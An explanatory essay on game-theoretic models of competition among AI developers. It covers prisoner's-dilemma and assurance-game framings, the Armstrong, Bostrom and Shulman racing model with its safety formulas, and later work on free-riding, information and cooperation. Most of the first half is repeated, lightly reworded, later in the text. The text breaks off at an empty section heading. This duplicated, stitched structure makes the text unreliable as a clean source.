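# Collective action among AI developers: racing, restraint and free-riding on rivals' caution

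## The case that competition drives safety down

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed human experts at most kinds of work. Many of the people who run these companies believe that such systems could cause a disaster, through misuse or because their makers lose control of them. None of the companies wants that, but precautions take time, staff and computing power, and a company that uses these for safety has less left for staying ahead of its rivals. This creates a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

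Some researchers expect competition among AI developers to reduce safety, while others think rivals can restrain one another because they all stand to lose from a disaster. They also disagree about whether a company that decides to be careful alone would lose business to less careful rivals or put pressure on them to match it. Much of the formal work uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and a pessimistic model from 2013 is still the usual starting point.

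### Care or speed

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, considers two developers who can each wait until they know how to make their system safe or rush to build it now. It scores the outcomes roughly as follows. If neither builds, nothing changes and both score 0. If one builds alone, it collects the prize, unless its system proves uncontrollable and both suffer the disaster. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. The illustrative values used here are 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster.

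| What the two developers do | Score if a rushed system has a 5% chance of disaster | Score if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It rushes, the rival holds back | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both rush | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back, the rival rushes | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which not cooperating pays best whatever the other side does. If the rival holds back, a developer scores 0.50 by rushing and 0 by holding back. If the rival rushes, it scores −0.45 by rushing and −1.40 by holding back. So both rush and score −0.45 each, although both would score 0 if they held back. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice, even if it sees that the outcome is bad.

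At 20 percent, a developer no longer gains by rushing against a cautious rival. The developers are now in an assurance game, where each does best by cooperating if the other does too, so the obstacle is trust. Both holding back is an equilibrium, but so is both rushing, because a developer that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing too (−1.80 against −2.60).

The changeover comes where the chance of disaster equals W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss in a disaster. That is 10 percent in the example, and 1 percent for someone who thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each named a probability of 10 percent or more, which would put them at or past that point on fairly modest assumptions. A reader of the essay objected that an executive who expects advanced AI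 to defeat ageing may value winning far more than those assumptions imply. The objection is a good one, because the classification depends on the ratio of W to D, which nobody but the executive can measure.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a similar distinction for rival countries. Competitors tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

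### What a careful developer gives away

When one developer is cautious, its rival benefits in two ways that the two-player game does not separate. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) separates them by describing restraint as having a "double role": it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, and it lowers the careful developer's own chance of winning.

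A developer free-rides when it benefits from others' caution without making the sacrifices that caution requires. It can benefit from the shared safety, as a town enjoys cleaner air when its neighbour fits filters, or it can take the customers and the lead that the careful developer has given up. A company that cares nothing for market share might still leave safety to others, and one that worries a great deal about disaster might still refuse to slow down because a rival would get ahead.

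In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the added risk from racing comes from the contest for the commercial prize and how much from the shared hazard. Gan models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Removing the contest first eliminates over nine-tenths of that difference in risk, but the contest's share depends on the order of removal and averages 65 percent over both orders. In a milder version, where racing carries a 25 percent risk, the average is 44 percent and the shared hazard accounts for the larger part.

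These results are illustrative, because the inputs come largely from a published scenario and Gan set the labs' sensitivity to the contest so that they would race as fast as the scenario assumes. Still, both motives are large in both versions, so a remedy that addresses only one would leave much of the racing in place.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

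A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

µ is the largest possible difference in capability between teams, while dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. Skipping precautions therefore helps little when µ is high, because capability mostly decides the race. When µ is near zero, the race depends almost entirely on who takes the fewest precautions, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take none.

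Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge.

**No information.** No team knows any capability, including its own. That sounds odd, but it describes a field in which people know their budgets and have little idea how hard the problem is. All teams are in the same position, so all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s·e, so the gain is ε·s·e/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. In equilibrium the two balance:

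s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. Below that point, the risk rises with the number of teams, n. Extra rivals don't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but they make it less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer the consequences of its own shortcuts.

**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x. In equilibrium the most capable team wins, so a team at x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A small cut in safety carries it past rivals slightly more capable than itself. Balancing that gain against the added risk gives

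s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

The more capable a team is, the more care it can take over safety. Averaged over the winner's likely capability, the risk of disaster is 1 − n·µ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.

**Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability, and what counts is the gap Δ between the top team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must drop to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader is secure as long as the first amount is no larger than the second, so it chooses

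s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build AI, each of which knows every team's capability. Capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and e measures how much each team dislikes a rival winning. A leader far ahead can take full precautions, but a leader with a rival close behind takes almost none. The overall risk of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is below e. For larger µ, the risk increases by a further term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

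With µ = 2 the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The two-team race at full enmity is easy to check by hand. With private information, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the leader is perfectly safe in the quarter of races where its lead exceeds one point and accepts some risk in the rest, which gives a total risk of 5/12.

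*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 extension of the model, calculates the teams' average payoff, which shows how much they lose by skimping on precautions. At full enmity, each team's expected payoff is the chance that the winner's system works, divided by the number of teams. For five teams with private information, that is about 0.07 each. If all five took full precautions, the most capable team would still win, but there would be no risk of disaster and each team's expected payoff would be 0.20, so skimping loses them about two-thirds of what they could have had.

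### Why knowing more can be worse

The ranking across the columns also surprised the model's creators. Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know how strong it is always has a fair chance of winning, so it always has something to lose from a shortcut. A team that learns it is weak expects to win rarely, so it has little reason to protect the outcome. Slightly stronger rivals know this and cut their own safety to stay ahead, which puts pressure on the teams above them in turn.

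With private information, a reckless team wins only if every team is weak. The probability of this falls as 1/µⁿ, where µ is the importance of capability and n is the number of teams. With public information, a reckless team can win whenever the top two teams are close in capability, and the probability of that falls much more slowly, as 1/µ. The risk under public information therefore grows relative to the risk under private information as capability becomes more important.

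There are exceptions, even in ordinary cases. For two teams with enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 0.56 with private information and 0.42 with public information. Skimping on safety helps a team so much here that even the strongest possible team, if it knows only its own capability, chooses a safety level of at most two-thirds. But a leader that can see its rival is half a point behind can choose full safety.

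Extra teams also don't always add danger. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 4, with private information, the risk is 0.047 with two teams and 0.040 with five. The most capable of five teams is seldom very weak, so a winner that skimps on safety tends to skimp less than it would with two teams.

On this basis, Armstrong and colleagues advised reducing enmity, encouraging teams to merge, and in some conditions keeping capabilities secret. They also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. When *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, the abstract included the caveat "should these results persist in more realistic models".

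### Do the results persist?

The most obvious omission from the 2013 Armstrong model is luck. The highest score always wins, so a tiny gain in speed can decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the lower-scoring side win sometimes. It covers two states, but the algebra would also apply to two companies. It adds a parameter for decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead produces a win. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong's.

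Part of the information result still holds, since knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. The warning about openness is weaker, because public information is more dangerous than private only in highly decisive races. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6. Even at the extreme, the added risk from openness can be small. For those same values, the original formulas give a risk of about 0.49 in both cases. I would not want to base a case for secrecy on this difference.

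## The case that competition drives safety down

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed human experts at most kinds of work. Many of the people who run these companies also believe that such systems could cause a disaster, through misuse or because their makers lose control of them. None of the companies wants that, but precautions take time, staff and computing power, and a company that uses these for safety has less left for staying ahead of its rivals. This creates a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

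Some researchers expect competition to make AI less safe. Others think rivals can restrain one another, since they all stand to lose from a disaster. Researchers also disagree about whether a company that is careful alone would simply lose business to less careful rivals or would put pressure on them to match it. Much of the formal work uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it still usually starts from a pessimistic 2013 model.

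### Care or speed

In a simple model of the race, each of two developers either waits until it knows how to make its system safe or rushes to build it now. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, scores the outcomes roughly as follows. If neither builds, both score 0. If one builds alone, it wins, unless its system proves uncontrollable and both suffer a disaster. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system affects the outcome. Illustrative values are 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster.

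| What the two developers do | Score if a rushed system has a 5% chance of disaster | Score if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It rushes, the rival holds back | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both rush | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back, the rival rushes | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side scores higher by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, rushing brings 0.50 instead of 0. If the rival rushes, rushing brings −0.45 instead of −1.40. So both rush and score −0.45 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone, even if both can see that the outcome is bad.

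At 20 percent, a developer no longer gains by rushing against a cautious rival. The developers are now in an assurance game, where each does best by cooperating if the other does too, so the obstacle is trust. Both holding back is an equilibrium, but so is both rushing, because a developer that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing too (−1.80 against −2.60).

The changeover comes when the chance of disaster equals W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. That threshold is 10 percent in the example, and 1 percent for someone who thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each named a probability of 10 percent or more, which would put them at or past that threshold on fairly modest assumptions. A reader of the essay objected that an executive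 who expects advanced AI to defeat ageing may value winning far more than those assumptions imply. The objection has force because the classification depends on how the executive weighs winning against disaster, which outsiders cannot measure.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, makes a similar distinction for rival countries. Competitors tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, though cooperation becomes more stable.

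### What a careful developer gives away

A rival benefits from another developer's caution in two ways, which the two-player game does not distinguish. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, separates them by giving restraint a "double role". Restraint lowers both the chance of a catastrophe that would hit everyone and the careful developer's own chance of winning.

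Free-riding means benefiting from others' caution without sharing the burden, and the benefit can be of two kinds. A rival may enjoy the shared safety, as a town enjoys cleaner air when its neighbour fits filters, or it may take the customers and the lead that the careful developer has given up. A company could leave safety to others even if it cared nothing for market share, and one that worried a great deal about disaster could still refuse to slow down because that would let a rival take the lead.

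In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to compare how much the contest for the commercial prize and the shared hazard each contribute to risk. Gan models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Removing the contest first eliminates over nine-tenths of that difference in risk. The contest's share depends on which factor is removed first, and it averages 65 percent across both orders. In a milder version, where full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the contest's average share is 44 percent and the shared hazard accounts for the larger part.

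These results are illustrative, because several key inputs come from a published scenario and Gan set the labs' sensitivity to the contest so that they would race as fast as the scenario assumes. Still, both motives are large in both versions, so a remedy that addresses only one could leave much of the racing in place.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that much later work builds on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability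 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. Enmity runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, while differences in capability can be worth up to µ points. Dropping precautions therefore helps little when µ is high, because skill decides the race. If µ is near zero, recklessness decides it, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

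What the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. That sounds odd, but it describes a field in which people know their budgets and have little idea how hard the problem is. All teams are in the same position, so all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team trim its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s·e, so the gain is ε·s·e/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. In equilibrium the two balance:

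s = µ/(en), with a ceiling of 1.

The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. Extra rivals do not change what a team gains from a given shortcut, but they reduce its expected loss, because a team's shortcuts hurt it only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals.

If each team knows its own capability, x, and nobody else's, the most capable team wins in equilibrium, so a team at x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A small cut in safety carries it past rivals slightly more capable than itself. Balancing that gain against the added risk gives

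s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1.

Strong teams have more room to take precautions than weak teams, which skimp on them. Averaging over the winner's likely capability gives a disaster risk of 1 − n·µ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, what counts is the gap Δ between the top team and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must drop to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader is secure as long as winning is worth no more to the runner-up than losing, so it chooses

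s = Δ/e, with the same ceiling.

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", when teams know one another's capabilities, a leader far enough ahead can be perfectly safe, but one with a close rival takes almost no precautions. Suppose there are n teams, their capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and e measures how much each team dislikes a rival winning. The overall risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is below e. For larger µ, a further term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ], is added.

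With µ = 2 the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In a two-team race at full enmity with private information, each team sets its safety at half its capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the winning team's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the leader is perfectly safe in the quarter of races where it leads by more than one point and less than fully safe in the rest, which brings the total risk to 5/12.

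*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model and includes a formula for the teams' average payoff. At full enmity, a team's expected payoff is the probability that the winner's system works, divided by the number of teams. With five teams and private information, this is about 0.07 each. If all five took full precautions, the most capable team would still win, but there would be no risk of disaster and each could expect 0.20. Racing therefore reduces each team's expected payoff by about two-thirds.

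### Why knowing more can be worse

In this model, teams are safest when they don't know how capable they are, because each then has a fair chance of winning and so has something to lose from a shortcut. A team that learns it is weak expects to win rarely, so it has little reason to take precautions. Slightly stronger teams then cut their own safety to stay ahead of it, and the teams above them do the same.

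If each team knows just its own capability, the winner is very reckless only when every team is weak. The probability of this falls as 1/µⁿ, where µ is the importance of capability and n is the number of teams. If all capabilities are public, a close second is enough to make the winner very reckless, and the probability of this falls much more slowly, as 1/µ. Public information therefore compares worst with private information when capability matters most.

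In some cases, public information lowers the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 0.56 under private information and 0.42 under public information. Safety shortcuts matter so much in this case that even the strongest possible team chooses at most two-thirds safety if it knows only its own capability. A leader that can see its rival is half a point behind in capability can choose full safety.

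Adding teams does not always increase the risk either. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 4, with private information, the risk is 0.047 with two teams and 0.040 with five. The highest of five capability draws is seldom very low, so a winner that skimps on safety tends to skimp less.

Armstrong and colleagues used these results to recommend reducing enmity, encouraging teams to merge and, in some conditions, keeping capabilities secret. They also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They hedged the abstract of the paper, published in *AI & Society* in 2016, with the words "should these results persist in more realistic models".

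### Do the results persist?

The most obvious omission from the 2013 Armstrong model is luck. The highest scorer always wins, so a tiny speed advantage can decide the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the lower-scoring side win sometimes. It models two states, but the same algebra would apply to two companies. It adds a parameter called decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead turns into victory. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the Armstrong model.

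Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing one's own capability, so part of the information result survives. The warning about openness holds up less well and gives little support for a policy of secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information more dangerous than private only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, with enmity 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the order flips at a decisiveness of 6. Even at the extreme of decisiveness, the penalty for openness can be small. For those same values, the original formulas put both risks at about 0.49.

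The effect of sharing also depends on whether developers only learn how capable a rival is or gain the rival's capabilities themselves. In Gan's model, labs that all published their capability findings immediately would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This is a limiting case, since real releases are late and incomplete.

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a company that comes second can still lose control of a system during testing. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count towards overall safety, the risk rose in all three states of knowledge, because each company then kept less of the benefit of its own precautions.

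Polborn goes further and assumes that the least restrained developer sets the level of danger for everyone. All developers then settle on the same level of recklessness, and the one that values winning most determines the minimum. This bears on another simplification, that every team feels the same enmity. In Polborn's model, differences in how much developers value winning do not average out, and one very eager competitor is enough to raise the danger for all.

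Models disagree about how the number of competitors affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level.) In Polborn's earlier model, however, risk is highest with two rivals, as long as nobody values the prize above the loss from a catastrophe. In a worked example where the prize is worth a tenth of that loss and the contest strongly favours the front-runner, the safest equilibrium carries a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two developers and 32 percent with five.

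The results differ because the models make different assumptions about when a shortcut is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's shortcut matters only if that team wins, so having more competitors weakens the deterrent. In Polborn's, a shortcut can kill those who take it whether or not they win, and having more competitors only makes it less likely to benefit them. Gan's results fall in between. If each lab adds its own fixed hazard, each may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calibrated because there are more sources of hazard.

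Abraham and colleagues complain that the Armstrong model leaves out the incentives behind the teams' investment decisions. This is only partly fair, because the model does include payoffs, though it gives teams no option of staying out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues address this gap and find that, above a critical number of firms, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A chief executive can therefore sincerely warn of disaster while investing billions in the race. The results in the paper's abstract concern market structure and resources, so they don't change what Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded about information.

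The pessimistic conclusion may depend most on the assumption that each developer chooses once, at the same time as the others, and never revises. A real company can watch its rivals and react, or add precautions late because its leaders have come to think the next system is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that both the Armstrong and the Bueno de Mesquita models make this assumption. In their own model, where firms can change speed at any time, restraint is sometimes an equilibrium, but hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain.

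## The case that rival developers can cooperate

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

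Those are the preferences of players in an assurance game. Whether companies that share this wish actually restrain themselves depends on what each would gain by cheating and how soon the others would notice.

### Why ordinary incentives may fall short

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) looked at the first of these in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. They define responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, on evidence most people would accept. That can mean testing a system for longer, delaying its release or abandoning it. Companies cooperate when each maintains an acceptable level of this work, and they can still compete in everything else.

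In most industries, customers, courts and regulators penalize companies for carelessness. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. But they doubted that the same pressures were strong enough in AI.

Customers can't pay extra for the safer system if they can't tell which one it is, and even the makers of a neural network struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor plan if an accident might be irreversible.

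Liability has gaps too. Many of the people an AI system might harm, such as a defendant whom a court's risk-assessment software misjudges, never bought it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are hard to trace to one company. And a company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost far more.

Regulators could fill these gaps, but they would need to understand the technology in detail, and companies can leave a country whose rules they dislike. A sudden jump in capability would make matters worse, because a company with an enormous lead might have little to fear from customers or courts.

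The collective action problem arises only if developers gain from moving faster than their rivals, and they may not. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules. Some of the business research that Askell and colleagues cite finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

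### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues set out the choice in a table with letters for payoffs. With illustrative numbers instead, one company's payoffs might look like this:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 4 | 1 |

They identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate. Four of them change a number in the table, and the fifth, trust, changes how likely the company thinks each column is.

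| Factor | Definition | Effect in the table |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that others will cooperate | Raises p, the chance that the rival is careful |
| Shared upside | A higher expected value for mutual cooperation | Raises the 3 |
| Low exposure | A lower expected cost of cooperating when the rival does not | Raises the 0 |
| Low advantage | A lower expected value for failing to return a rival's cooperation | Lowers the 4 |
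| Shared downside | A lower expected value when neither cooperates | Lowers the 1 |

With these payoffs, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If a company believes its rival will be careful with probability p, it can expect 3p from being careful and 4p + (1 − p) from cutting corners. Cutting corners therefore always yields one point more, however much the company trusts its rival.

Suppose buyers start to avoid any company that is visibly less careful than its rival, so that the payoff for cutting corners against a careful rival falls from 4 to 2. If the other payoffs stay the same, this is an assurance game. Being careful is better against a careful rival (3 against 2), but cutting corners is still better against a careless one (1 against 0). The company should be careful if 3p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), which is true when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful.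 Raising the 3 to 4, raising the 0 to 0.5 or lowering the 1 to 0.5 would each reduce that threshold to one-third.

A prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game only if a company does better by matching a careful rival than by cutting corners, which takes more shared upside or less advantage from cheating. After that, exposure and shared downside affect how much the company must trust its rival for being careful to be its best choice. A fine of 2 for cutting corners, whatever the rival does, would lower the bottom row to 2 and −1. The company would then do best by being careful whether or not its rival was.

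*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper, has examples from other industries. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so they lost little if a competitor elsewhere kept using it (low exposure). A company that departs from the USB standard gains little, because its plugs won't fit most devices (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants, because one failure can damage trust in all of them (shared downside).

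The nuclear example is encouraging, but it involved a government regulator as well as companies. Askell and colleagues note that the institute has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with the regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

### Four strategies

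Askell and colleagues propose four strategies and connect each to the factors it would improve.

| Strategy | Example | Factors it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Promote accurate beliefs about cooperation | Correct the idea that companies' interests conflict more than they do | Low exposure and low advantage; wider dialogue also improves trust, shared upside and shared downside |
| Collaborate on research | Solve a safety problem jointly | Low exposure and low advantage; knowing who is working on what adds trust and shared downside, and joint projects for public benefit add shared upside |
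| Open development to oversight | Explain release decisions and let outsiders examine systems | High trust, low exposure and low advantage; opening up in stages also adds shared downside |
| Reward high standards | Praise, fines, or early access to new computing power | All five |

Almost every strategy affects almost every factor, so the list gives little help in choosing among strategies. The payoff table is more useful because it shows that building trust alone can't get a company out of a prisoner's dilemma. Legal penalties can, and so can openness, but only if customers, regulators or rivals respond when they see a company cutting corners.

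### When rivals can respond

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff table in which each company chooses only once can make the problem look harder than it is. If companies choose repeatedly, each has a reason to be careful early on, to earn trust and avoid retaliation. But if AI advances very quickly, they may have few chances to respond to each other, which makes the situation more like a single choice.

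In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and the rate at which disasters arrive rises or stays level as the leader moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

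Until then, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is how fast its rival's progress reduces it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms care only about profit, and they discount future profit at rate r. If they also cared about harm to the public, restraint would be easier to sustain.

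Two firms that start level at the safety threshold could avoid the risk of disaster by both moving at speed g. Their profits would then grow at g(α − β), and each firm's total payoff, per unit of starting profit, would be 1/[r − g(α − β)]. If both raced, profits would grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster could end them. Each firm's payoff would then be 1/[r − (α − β) + λ], where λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing the same payoff as the actual, changing hazard.

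The firms' behavior depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms earn more by racing, even after allowing for the chance of disaster. They then have no collective action problem with each other, so pressure to slow down must come from people who bear the risk without sharing the profit.

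The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a leading firm gives up when it slows down alone. If the hazard exceeds this cutoff, a period of safety is worth the lost growth even if the rival never slows down.

In between, the firms are in an assurance game. The effective hazard in the example is 0.9, so joint pacing yields a payoff of 1/2.5, or 0.40, and joint racing yields 1/2.9, or 0.345. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival. If it slows to speed g, a racing rival catches up after 0.2 time units. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety, and its total payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. If the rival slows down after catching up, the leader's payoff is about 0.370. Whether the leader should slow down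 therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

Pacing in this model involves no punishment. A firm that is behind races until it draws level, and a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety waits for it. But firms that have gone too far past the threshold don't stop, because the capabilities they have built stay dangerous during a pause. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other values, the formulas imply that two level firms would stop racing only if they were within about 0.06 units of the threshold.

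Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and pacing would be the only stable behaviour of the two at a constant hazard of 0.9. Greater patience can also help when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to dangers later in a race.

### What threats add

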